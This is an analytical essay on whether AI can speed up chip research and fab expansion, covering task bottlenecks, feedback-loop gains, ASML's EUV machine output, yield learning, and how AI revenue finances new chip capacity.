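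Neither answer includes a way to measure the share today. A company could count tasks, working hours or money, and get three different results. If AI writes most of the code for a new chip but engineers spend longer checking it, the share of tasks automated goes up, but the saving in effort may be small. A claim that AI has automated a fifth of hardware research would therefore not mean much without evidence that the research was going faster.

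### When tasks cannot replace one another

The most serious objection is about how research tasks fit together. Under the basic condition, more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. For example, a lab might run far more simulations and so need fewer experiments. If AI does a fifth of the research under this condition and its effort rises a thousandfold, total research effort rises about fourfold (1,000 to the power of 0.2).

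Suppose instead that every project needs a fixed amount of every task. Cutting the time for a fifth of the work to zero then makes the project only 25 percent faster, because the other four fifths take as long as before. Charles Jones, who also worked on the study of Moore's Law, made a similar argument about AI in 2025, that the tasks it can't do become bottlenecks and improving the rest hardly helps.

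A made-up example shows what this does to the loop. Let AI start out as fast as a person at its fifth of the tasks, with a β of 0.2. The loop gain is now the share of a project's time that AI's tasks still take up, divided by β:

| AI's speed at its tasks, compared with a person | Share of project time they take | Loop gain | Tasks AI must do to keep the loop gain at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20% | 1 | 20% |
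| 10 times | 2.4% | 0.12 | 71% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 0.01 | 96% |

If AI's share of the tasks stays fixed at one fifth, the feedback loop nearly stops. A low β helps only for a while, because the faster AI gets at its tasks, the less there is to gain from speeding it up further.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks weaken the loop but argue that they "do not overturn the result if task automation advances sufficiently fast". As a rough guide to that speed, in the last column of the example AI would have to go from doing a fifth of the tasks to doing nearly three quarters by the time it was 10 times as fast as a person, and almost all of them by the time it was 100 times as fast.

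For software research this is at least imaginable, since nearly all of the work happens on computers. In hardware, the last few percent of tasks are likely to include processing test wafers and building prototype machines, which better reasoning alone can't do. Researchers might find ways around some of this, for instance by replacing test wafers with simulations, so assuming fixed proportions is probably too pessimistic. Chips presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, and where they fall affects the outcome more than whether β is 0.2 or 0.3, so a better estimate of β from old research budgets would not settle much.

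### Whether growth explodes and when

Even a loop that passes the condition can take decades to do anything dramatic. Suppose human research effort stays fixed, chips currently improve by 35 percent a year, and AI takes over a fixed share f of hardware research. Ignoring bottlenecks and physical limits, the idea production function then gives

*years until the singularity = 1 / ((f − β) × 0.35)*

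| AI's share of hardware research | Loop gain | What happens to the growth rate | Singularity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | Halves in 29 years | Never |
| 20% | 1 | Stays at 35% | Never |
| 25% | 1.25 | Doubles in 29 years | After 57 years |
| 50% | 2.5 | Doubles in 5 years | After 10 years |
| 100% | 5 | Doubles in 2 years | After 4 years |

At 25 percent automation, the loop is explosive by definition, but over ten years growth would rise only from 35 to about 42 percent a year, and ordinary swings in investment could easily hide that increase. In the 10 percent row, the loop fades, but it can still keep progress going for considerably longer than it would last without any AI, when the growth rate would halve in 14 years.

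The bottom rows have a different problem. The basic model has no construction delay, so every improvement in chip technology immediately benefits all the AI that does research. With full automation, the growth rate doubles within two years, which is about the time it takes to make four successive batches of chips and less than it usually takes to build a fab. Real chip production could not speed up that quickly, so the generation time would determine the pace of growth instead.

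AI may shorten these delays, as the Forethought researchers expect, but this is much less certain for machines and buildings than for design. The singularity within six years comes from a model without delays, so it is not a forecast of when the world will have vastly more computing power.

### Why the two sides are so far apart

In an earlier example, a hundredfold rise in AI effort cut the cost of chips by 5 percent, which gave a loop gain of about 0.01. With returns to research of 5, the same rise would improve chips about ten billionfold. Few people would defend the second figure as a prediction, since chips would reach physical limits first. But both figures come from ordinary reasoning about the same industry, and the gap between them is far too large to be measurement error.

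Estimates of the gains from fab tools and from hardware research differ because they describe different activities. A fab tool improves an existing process, which can only get so good, just as yield cannot exceed 100%. Research replaces the process with a new one. Better scheduling and maintenance could not have turned a 1971 chip factory into a 2014 one. That took 43 years of research, during which transistor counts rose by a factor of about three million.

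Sceptics who point to savings of a few percent in fabs are therefore right about fabs, but those savings are little evidence about research. The optimists' evidence is also incomplete, because the historical returns measure what people achieved with growing budgets, equipment that improved every year and an expanding market, not what AI adds to hardware research now. AlphaChip and similar tools are too narrow to supply the missing evidence.

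Research budgets are a good place to look for the missing evidence. Going by the past, chip companies have to raise their research effort by about 15 percent for each doubling of transistor counts. If AI did a large enough share of the work, they could keep up the pace on a constant budget, including the cost of running the AI. If it did more than that, progress would speed up on the same budget. But budgets would probably rise during an AI boom, and outsiders would need a breakdown of the spending to separate AI's effect from that of the extra money.

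## What limits how fast fabs can expand

Even a better chip has to be made in a fab, and a new fab takes years to build. SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, projects that the world's leading-edge capacity, measured in wafers, will grow 14 percent a year. At that rate, capacity would double every 5.3 years, whereas Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doubling about every 12 months.

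AI chip production can grow faster than fab capacity for a while, because the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Their share could double twice, to about 48 percent, without any new fabs if makers of phones and laptops used correspondingly fewer dies. A third doubling would bring it to about 96 percent. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging don't have similar room for growth, since the same designers already used over 90 percent of both.

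How fast fab capacity grows depends on how many fabs companies are willing to start and how many their suppliers can equip. Long construction times delay new capacity but don't by themselves slow its growth. If companies start 20 percent more fabs each year than the year before, they will eventually finish 20 percent more each year too, whether a fab takes two years or five. The delay still matters for the feedback loop, because chips can't be used for the next expansion until they are made.

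### From building site to full production

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that building a fab takes about 18 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the US. South Korea seems closer to the US figure. Samsung plans to break ground on its first fab at Yongin, near Seoul, in October 2026 and start operating it in 2029, 27 to 38 months later, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). SK Hynix is already building its first fab there and aims to start production in October 2027.

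The owner has to order machines long before the building is ready. The Korea Times reports that delivery typically takes 18 months to two years. If a company in Taiwan orders its EUV machines on the day construction starts, they may arrive up to six months after the building is finished. In the US, they would arrive more than a year before the building is finished. Faster construction therefore helps a slow builder a lot, but it helps a fast one only if the machines also arrive sooner.

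The Samsung engineer estimates that ASML needs four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine months including set-up in the fab. The fab then has to reach a good yield, which has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge. A company copying a process it already runs elsewhere can presumably do this faster.

| Step | Usual time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
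| Constructing the fab | 18 months (Taiwan) to 38 months (US) | Better planning, quicker permits, faster building work |
| Getting an EUV machine | 18 to 24 months from the order | Earlier orders, faster assembly |
| Setting up the machine in the fab | 3 to 4 months | More installation crews |
| Making one batch of wafers | 3 to 6 months | Less waiting between machines |
| Raising the yield of a new process | 1 to 2 years | Faster diagnosis, fewer rounds of trials |

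Suppose set-up takes four months, yield learning takes 18, and each step begins when the previous one ends. A US fab, which takes 38 months to build, then reaches full production 60 months after groundbreaking (38 + 4 + 18). A Taiwanese fab takes 46 months (24 + 4 + 18). The 24 months is the wait for EUV machines, which takes longer than construction there.

### ASML's output of EUV machines

Every leading-edge fab that makes current AI chips needs EUV machines, so ASML's output limits how many such fabs the world can equip. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type, called low-NA, at around 65 machines in 2026. It plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives the figure for 2025 and works out what the planned increases amount to:

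| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – |
| 2026 (expected) | About 65 | 48% |
| 2027 (planned) | About 85 | 30% |
| 2028 (under study) | About 110 | 30% |

In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this would not meet demand. The company is considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Its yearly output would then be nearly 2.8 times its 2025 output.

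ASML's own factories seem to limit how many machines it can make. Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers were not the limiting factor, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics and whose polishing work is slow and exacting. Jacobs (2026), in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, describes some of the difficulties in ASML's factories. Each machine takes months to assemble, a single missing part can stall the final assembly, and the Netherlands is short of workers.

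Floor space matters too. If a machine takes five months to assemble and ASML makes 65 a year, about 27 are under assembly at any time:

*machines under assembly = 65 × 5/12 ≈ 27*

To make 110 a year in the same 27 places, ASML would have to cut assembly time to about three months. Fouquet told analysts in July that the company could reach its 2028 target by making better use of its existing cleanrooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The plan includes shorter assembly. AI could plausibly help, since planning the work and tracing faults during testing are partly office work.

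New buildings take much longer. Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* (2025) reported that the first employees might move into a new campus near Eindhoven by 2028, sooner than ASML had first expected. The obstacles included an overstretched power grid, a nitrogen problem, and land that ASML had yet to secure. Khaleej Times now gives 2029 for the first phase of the expansion. AI can draft a planning application in minutes, but local authorities and environmental groups still get time to respond to it.

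### More wafers from each machine

Wafer capacity is growing faster than the number of machines because newer machines are faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that 30 percent more EUV machines in 2027 would mean about 45 percent more added wafer capacity. A model due in 2027 can process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. ASML has also demonstrated a stronger light source that should allow about 330 an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That would be an increase of about 7.5 percent a year from 230 in 2026.

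Chipmakers can also get more out of the machines they already have. ASML (2026) says many of its upgrades are largely software, so they take little machine time and raise output immediately. Customers have been buying many of these upgrades. In an October interview, transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), Dassen expected ASML's service and upgrade business to grow by about 50 percent in 2026, up from the "over 30 percent" he forecast in July.

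Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers had 300 low-NA machines in service at the start of 2026. An upgrade that made them all 5 percent faster would add as much capacity as 15 new machines, nearly a quarter of ASML's output for the year, without requiring new buildings.

With the same starting point, ASML's deliveries would increase the number of machines by 22 percent in 2026, 23 percent in 2027 and 24 percent in 2028. All three figures are well above the 14 percent growth SEMI projects for wafers. Newer chips and memory need more EUV passes per wafer, which could explain part of the difference. SEMI's projection may also predate the surge in orders, in which case 14 percent is too low a baseline.

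Upgrading existing machines could be an unusually fast way for AI to increase chip output. If AI found better control software for EUV machines, existing fabs could print more wafers within months. But nobody outside ASML can tell how much improvement remains, and the light source and moving parts eventually limit it. The gain would also be smaller in a fab where other machines couldn't keep up.

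### Memory, packaging, power and technicians

Memory makers also need EUV machines, so they compete with the makers of AI processors for ASML's output. According to Tom's Hardware, memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by about 75 percent over the year. In July, it expected sales for advanced logic to grow by a little over 25 percent.

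The new memory capacity will arrive gradually. ASML told analysts that the largest sites would start operating in phases over the coming years. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that the memory shortage will last through 2027. SK Hynix's first Yongin fab isn't due to start until October 2027, and its first wafers will take months to finish.

Packaging may be quicker to expand. Memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025, perhaps because packaging capacity had grown quickly, though memory may just have become scarcer. TSMC's CoWoS packaging doesn't need EUV machines, so it can grow without waiting for ASML.

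Jacobs points out that chipmakers also have to secure electricity, along with cleanroom space, before they can run the machines they have ordered. A shortage of power at data centres could slow fab expansion too, because chipmakers have less reason to build fabs if data centres can't power more chips. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that such a shortage and concerns about financing AI investment could both hurt ASML.

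The shortage of technicians looks easier to fix. The Samsung engineer cites industry projections that 39 percent of technician jobs in chip factories may be vacant by 2030, with a shortfall of 90,000 skilled people. But an entry-level course takes 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification two years, both less time than building a fab in the US. AI could also help write and teach the courses. If companies start training early enough, they should have technicians by the time the machines arrive.

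### Why yield learning needs real wafers

A new process starts with a low yield. Engineers make wafers, find out why some of the chips failed, change the process and make more wafers. A good enough simulation could in principle replace much of this, but the Samsung engineer, who works on yield, thinks even very capable AI would need to make real wafers.

Interactions between production steps are one limit on how fast fabs can expand. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and the same defect might also come from dirt, a machine drifting out of calibration or a variation in the materials. Current physical models don't capture all these interactions, particularly at sizes where quantum effects matter. If the fab's sensors didn't record the cause, better analysis of the existing data won't find it.

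Other faults appear only when the fab runs at volume, and engineers can't simulate a kind of fault they don't yet know exists. If a fault affects one wafer in 500, a test on 25 wafers has a 95 percent chance of missing it, while a fab that processes 1,000 wafers a day will produce about two faulty wafers daily.

Each round of experiments is also slow. If a batch takes four months to make and engineers need another month to analyse it, five successive rounds take 25 months. Instant analysis would cut that to 20 months, only a fifth less. AI could save more by choosing better experiments. If three rounds were then enough, and analysis were still instant, the process would take 12 months.

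A saving of that size may be possible. In Lam Research's simulated contest, engineers working with algorithms cut the cost of finding an etching recipe by about half, but one etching step is far simpler than a complete process. Real fabs also overlap their batches and measure wafers partway through, so they already learn faster than this example suggests, and AI would have less waiting to remove.

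New machines also take time to become reliable, because some faults appear only after weeks or months of use. ASML began developing high-NA EUV machines, which print finer detail than standard EUV machines, more than ten years ago. Intel has exposed over a million wafers with them, but their uptime is only now approaching 90 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC does not plan to use them in volume until about 2030.

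### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The engineer also estimated how fast capacity would grow, given these delays, if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed from tomorrow. AI would diagnose defects, search for better process settings, plan construction and improve technician training. The engineer expects better planning to save three to six months of construction, but expects little change in how fast ASML can build machines or fabs can process wafers. By this estimate, capacity would grow 20 to 30 percent faster, at 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year instead of 14.

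| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI's projection | 14% | 5.3 years | 3.7 times |
| With AI, low estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 years | 4.7 times |
| With AI, high estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 years | 5.3 times |

The estimate stays the same even with capable humanoid robots. Leading-edge fabs already automate nearly everything except repairs and maintenance, and purpose-built machines do the repetitive work better than a humanoid could. A robot could cause enormous losses by fitting the wrong seal, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. The engineer thinks even perfectly reliable robots might raise production by less than 1 percent. This argument is about running a fab, and it applies much less to using robots to build fabs or assemble EUV machines.

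The engineer is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the 20 to 30 percent ultimately a guess. One way to judge it is to work out what share of the time needed for an expansion would have to be office work. If AI does that share p ten times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, then

*speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.9p)*

A speed-up of 20 to 30 percent requires office work's share of the total time, p, to be between 19 and 26 percent. If the share is in that range, even infinitely fast office work would raise growth only to 17 to 19 percent a year, because the physical work would still take as long as before.

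If AI saves six months of construction and six months of yield learning at the US fab, the total falls from 60 months to 48, a 25 percent speed-up. The Taiwanese fab goes from 46 months to 40, a speed-up of only 15 percent, because its owner still has to wait for the EUV machines.

But both calculations treat a shorter delay as faster growth. If the number of new fabs depends on ASML's yearly output or on what companies are willing to spend, building faster means each fab opens sooner but doesn't increase the number of fabs. Growth speeds up only if the earlier chips help produce or pay for the next expansion, or if AI also raises the output of the scarcest machines.

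The estimate is more convincing for the two or three years the engineer gives for it than for the ten years in the table's last column. It may be too high even for the short period, because most of the machines arriving in the next 18 months are already on order. In that time, AI could add output mainly through better yield, scheduling and software upgrades. Over ten years, ASML could add buildings, train more people and redesign its machines for faster assembly, which makes the engineer's assumption that its output would hardly respond much harder to defend.

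The physical delays are also shorter than they first appear. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and even with several pours one after another, curing accounts for only part of a 38-month project. The US takes 20 months longer than Taiwan to build a fab, and curing presumably doesn't explain the difference, since it should take the same time in both places. The 20-month gap is more than three times the engineer's highest estimate of what AI would save in construction. Differences in permits, crew experience and how the work is organised probably explain much of it, so a country could build a good deal faster without faster-curing concrete or better AI.

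### How much of the delay is a choice

The engineer says the conclusion would change if, among other things, ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years with AI's help. (The engineer gives 65 as both a quarterly and a yearly figure, but ASML's figure is yearly.) ASML's plans for 2028 would cover between a third and two fifths of that increase. But ASML made these plans because customers ordered more machines, which suggests that output had been low partly for lack of orders.

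An older plan supports this. In 2022 ASML aimed to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but it shipped only 44 low-NA machines in 2025. A shortage of parts or people could explain some of the shortfall, but once demand surged, ASML raised output by nearly half in a year, which would have been very hard if it had already been at a physical limit. It had also expected to ship fewer immersion machines, an older type that fabs still need, but restored their output to the 2025 level of about 130 as orders came in.

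The bottleneck also seems to have moved within a few months, from fab construction to ASML's production of EUV machines. In January, Dolphin Research's *ASML (Trans)* (2026) attributed the drag on ASML's outlook to the pace at which its customers were building fabs. In the spring, ASML planned at least 80 EUV machines for 2027. By July the plan was about 85, which Dassen described as the balance between demand and supply. He added that ASML would look for ways to make more if customers wanted considerably more. In October, customers wanted more machines, but ASML could no longer promise to supply them.

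Fear of overcapacity is reasonable for a company that sells to an industry with booms and slumps. Suppose an extra place on the assembly line earns ASML €100 million if someone buys the machine and costs €50 million if nobody does. Adding it pays only if the probability of a sale, p, is high enough:

*p × 100 > (1 − p) × 50, which gives p > 1/3*

If a customer who cancels forfeits a down payment of €30 million, ASML's loss falls to €20 million and it needs only a one-in-six chance of a sale. These sums are invented, but ASML now asks for large down payments, which Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if customers cancel. The payments shift part of the risk to chipmakers, who have signed long-term agreements with their own customers.

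ASML also has less reason to hurry than a company with competitors. Dassen told analysts in July that strong demand gave ASML more flexibility on prices, and higher prices will start in 2027. A shortage therefore raises what ASML earns on each machine, although every machine it fails to make is a lost sale. For now it isn't accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, because it wants to check that customers will be ready for the machines and that it can deliver them.

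TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. A Korean industry official told The Korea Times that it was hard to call equipment supply a bottleneck yet, though it could become one if demand stayed this strong. The industry as a whole could still face a shortage, because large customers that order early may get their machines on time while others wait.

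Over the next two years, the limits are mostly physical, because ASML can't deliver many more machines than it has planned or open its new site before 2029. Over five to ten years, chip capacity growth probably depends more on how much demand suppliers are willing to bet on. If ASML kept raising its output by 30 percent a year, the number of EUV machines in service would eventually grow at that rate too, doubling every 2.6 years. That would be considerably faster than the engineer expects even with AI doing all the office work, but still much slower than doubling every year.

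## How AI revenue pays for more chips

Chipmakers build fabs to meet the demand they expect, and AI can raise that demand by earning money. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of AI chips, rents them out and earns enough to buy another $1.2 billion of chips. Chip output can then grow even if AI never improves a fab or a chip design, because the company orders more chips and manufacturers build more fabs to supply them. An efficiency gain, by contrast, produces more chips from the money and machines the industry already has.

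This money loop has its own loop gain. If 10 percent more AI computing power brings in 8 percent more revenue, and companies always spend the same share of revenue on chips, the gain is about 0.8. Extra supply tends to push prices down, which should keep the gain below 1. But in 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), even though the world's stock of AI computing power had tripled the year before. Demand was evidently growing faster than supply. This doesn't show that the gain is above 1, because customers may have been paying for better models, which more chips only partly explain.

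### From AI revenue to new fabs

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Epoch AI also cites reports that the company would double its spending on computing power from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. That $6 billion would be a little over half of Anthropic's quarterly revenue at the May rate, which is about $11 billion. Anthropic mostly rents its chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

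Those companies then build data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this capital spending is for things other than AI. Much of the total goes to Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

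Nvidia's orders go to TSMC, which took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, made up 68 percent of that revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year. SemiAnalysis puts the 2025 figure at about $41 billion. Capital spending is roughly 35 percent of revenue in both years, so it has been growing about as fast as sales.

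TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October investor call. It has just added another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Money that AI companies spend on chips today therefore pays for fabs that won't produce chips for another year or two.

Memory makers are also expanding. Micron estimates that sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI says some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Like the down payments ASML asks for, such an offer shifts much of the risk to the customer.

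| Link in the chain | Latest yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four cloud companies (2026 plans) | 77% |
| Nvidia's total revenue (quarter to July 2026) | 106% |
| TSMC's revenue (2026 forecast) | 44% |
| TSMC's capital spending (2026 plan) | About 50% |
| Leading-edge wafer capacity (SEMI's projection) | 14% |

Growth is much slower at the fab than at the data centre. Part of the extra money goes into higher prices and more expensive designs, and TSMC also makes phone chips, whose sales are growing more slowly. Each new generation of fab equipment also costs more per wafer. The 14 percent may rise once the fabs TSMC is building begin production, but TSMC's planned investment for 2026 equals less than 9 cents for every dollar the four cloud companies plan to spend.

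### Spending ahead of revenue

AI revenue doesn't yet cover this investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a company's ordinary business brings in, and for these five most of it comes from older products such as advertising, software and online shopping. Once capital spending exceeds this cash flow, the companies have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

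Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, one year's purchases cost about $200 billion a year before electricity and staff, which is more than four times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Each further year of purchases adds a similar annual cost. Anthropic's revenue is only part of what the equipment earns, however, because Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

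Outside finance lets chip output grow before AI has earned the money for it, but only while investors expect to get their money back. In the week that TSMC reported record profits, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, fell sharply. Zhang's article on TSMC's results, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, describes growing worries about the returns on AI investment and how companies will finance it. The recent boom in chip orders is therefore weak evidence that AI revenue can pay for continued growth in chip output. Even if the boom ended, the new fabs would remain and could keep making chips.

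### What makes AI computing power grow

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In other words, it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. If each chip uses the same amount of silicon, this growth has three sources:

*growth in AI computing power = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in computing power per chip*

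SEMI projects a factor of 1.14 for wafers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, gives a factor of 1.6 a year for better chips. AI's share of wafers then has to account for the remaining factor of 2.5/(1.14 × 1.6), or about 1.37. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Part of total growth |
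|---|---|---|
| More leading-edge wafers | 1.14 | About a seventh |
| Larger share of wafers for AI | 1.37 | About a third |
| More computing power per chip | 1.6 | About half |

The factor for AI's share is what remains after accounting for the other two, so any errors in those two also affect it. Epoch AI puts the share at about 11 percent in 2024 and 2025, which suggests it rose more slowly before 2026 than this factor implies. The supply of wafers suitable for AI chips may have grown faster than 14 percent, because SEMI's figure also covers older leading-edge processes.

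Some of the gain per chip also comes from putting more silicon into each one. Packaging capacity gives a rough check on this. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity was about twice as high in 2025 as in 2024, while newly installed AI computing power grew 2.7-fold. If packaging capacity tracks the amount of silicon, each unit of silicon provided only about 30 percent more computing power than in 2024. More silicon would then account for nearly three quarters of the growth, and better chips for the rest.

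These figures count only peak operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also lists an estimate that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second grew 2.6-fold. Better chips may therefore contribute more to useful work than the table suggests.

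Using the same chips for longer increases the computing that goes into one AI model. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Roughly 40 percent of that growth came from more chips, 27 percent from faster chips and 33 percent from longer training runs. Runs have become about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

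Keeping chips in service for longer adds even less. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips from the last two years make up 84 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Using every chip for five years instead of four would increase the computing power in service by less than 2 percent.

Savings of a few percent from AI tools are small compared with the current growth in AI computing power. A 3 percent cost saving spent entirely on more chips would add as much computing power as the industry now adds in about 12 days. Even McKinsey's optimistic figure of 17 percent for factory AI would equal less than two and a half months of growth. Wafer capacity alone grows far more slowly, so a 3 percent saving equals about 12 weeks of its growth. Small savings will matter more once the faster sources of growth run out.

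### When there are no more wafers to take

AI chip output can grow much faster than total wafer capacity without taking wafers from other products. Suppose the industry makes 100 leading-edge wafers a year, and 12 of them go to AI chips. If capacity grows by 14 percent a year and all the added wafers go to AI chips, AI's supply rises from 12 wafers to 26 in the first year, while phones and laptops keep their 88.

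| Year | All wafers | Wafers for AI | Growth in AI wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 12 | – |
| 1 | 114 | 26 | 117% |
| 2 | 130 | 42 | 61% |
| 3 | 148 | 60 | 43% |
| 4 | 169 | 81 | 34% |

The number of AI wafers more than doubles in the first year because it starts so small. After that, growth falls towards 14 percent, the growth rate of the whole industry. Taking wafers away from phones would keep AI's growth high for a few more years, but AI's share can't pass 100 percent.

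TSMC's 3-nanometre process is already close to this limit. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI-related chips use just under 60 percent of the process's wafers in 2026 and will use 86 percent in 2027, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If AI chips then took the remaining 14 percent, AI output on that process would rise by only about a sixth. SemiAnalysis also calculates that a quarter of the smartphone wafers would be enough to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

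AI's demand for memory is speeding up the shift of wafers from phones to AI chips. High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, The Decoder reports, so making more of it for AI leaves much less memory for everything else. Phones become more expensive, people buy fewer of them, and AI companies buy the processor wafers that phone makers give up. This source of wafers also runs out when phone makers have few left to give up.

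If AI's share of wafers stayed constant, AI computing power would grow only through higher wafer output and better chips. With the factors above, that is about 1.8-fold a year (1.14 × 1.6). If each unit of silicon improved by only 30 percent a year, growth would fall to about 1.5-fold. More investment could raise both figures. ASML's planned deliveries of EUV machines suggest that wafer capacity could grow by more than 14 percent a year, though long equipment lead times delay the increase.

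### Who keeps the savings

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5 percent a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Chips are so scarce that TSMC would probably keep most of any cost saving as profit.

A 3 percent cut in production costs would have saved TSMC about $470 million in that quarter and raised its margin by one percentage point. This would not have fully offset the margin's 1.3-point fall from the previous quarter, which was mainly due to starting up 2-nanometre production. Over a year, the saving would be about $1.9 billion, or 3 percent of TSMC's capital spending. If TSMC put all of it into new capacity and capacity growth rose in proportion to spending, capacity would grow by about 14.4 percent a year instead of 14 percent.

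TSMC probably wouldn't do even that, because a lack of money isn't limiting its expansion. Zhang reports that its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for investments, was NT$477 billion (about $15 billion) in the third quarter. In October it raised its sales forecast but left its investment budget unchanged. Its finance chief said spending would keep rising in line with customer demand.

Higher yields or faster machines add chips during a shortage, as long as there is enough memory and packaging to finish them. AI tools that raise output therefore matter more to the feedback loop right now than tools that only cut costs.

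Even if chipmakers passed on their savings, a designer such as Nvidia might keep them. Epoch AI's sales table implies that Nvidia's customers paid about $57 billion for AI chips in the first three quarters of 2024. The four largest designers together spent only $22 billion on components in all of 2024. The gap isn't all profit, because the component figure excludes design work and software. But even if a designer passed on all its savings, a 3 percent fall in component costs would lower the price of a chip by little more than 1 percent.

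High profits eventually encourage expansion. Elon Musk's Terafab project plans to build its own fab, and TSMC is discussing ways to use that fab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs it. Zhang quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that the company doesn't intend to leave business to others. If competition keeps growing, suppliers' current profits may lead to more chips in several years, but they increase output much less now.

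### The money loop in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Erdil and colleagues, puts this loop into equations. The model economy divides what it produces between consumption and investment. Some of the investment buys chips, fabs and data centres, and some pays for research on hardware and software. Together these increase "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks that people do and provides more AI workers for each task. The economy then produces more, which leaves more to invest.

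If expanding quickly cost nothing extra, the model economy could build a huge stock of chips almost at once. *GATE* therefore includes adjustment costs, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. Suppose, as an invented example, that building 10 fabs in a year costs an extra $1 billion in overtime, rushed orders and mistakes by new crews. If this extra cost grows with the square of the number of fabs built that year, building 20 in one year costs an extra $4 billion, while building 10 a year for two years costs an extra $2 billion. Rushing is worthwhile only if getting the second 10 fabs sooner earns more than the $2 billion difference.

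The *GATE* model predicts that AI investment and economic output can drive each other up, and that growth may accelerate as AI automates more tasks. The size of this effect depends on the user's assumptions, such as how much computing power full automation needs and how efficient hardware can become. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back production, and limits on energy or land can too. Because its forecasts vary with the assumptions, *GATE* is more useful for finding which ones lead to explosive growth than for predicting when it will happen.

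*GATE* probably overstates how much companies will invest. In its basic version, a planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to benefit consumers over the long run. Real investors don't know how capable AI will become. The model has an optional setting for that uncertainty, which *GATE* says should slow investment. The model also leaves out market power, so the planner never keeps chips scarce to protect profits. TSMC and ASML, by contrast, have to worry about paying for capacity that nobody uses.

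### Can investment keep outgrowing the economy?

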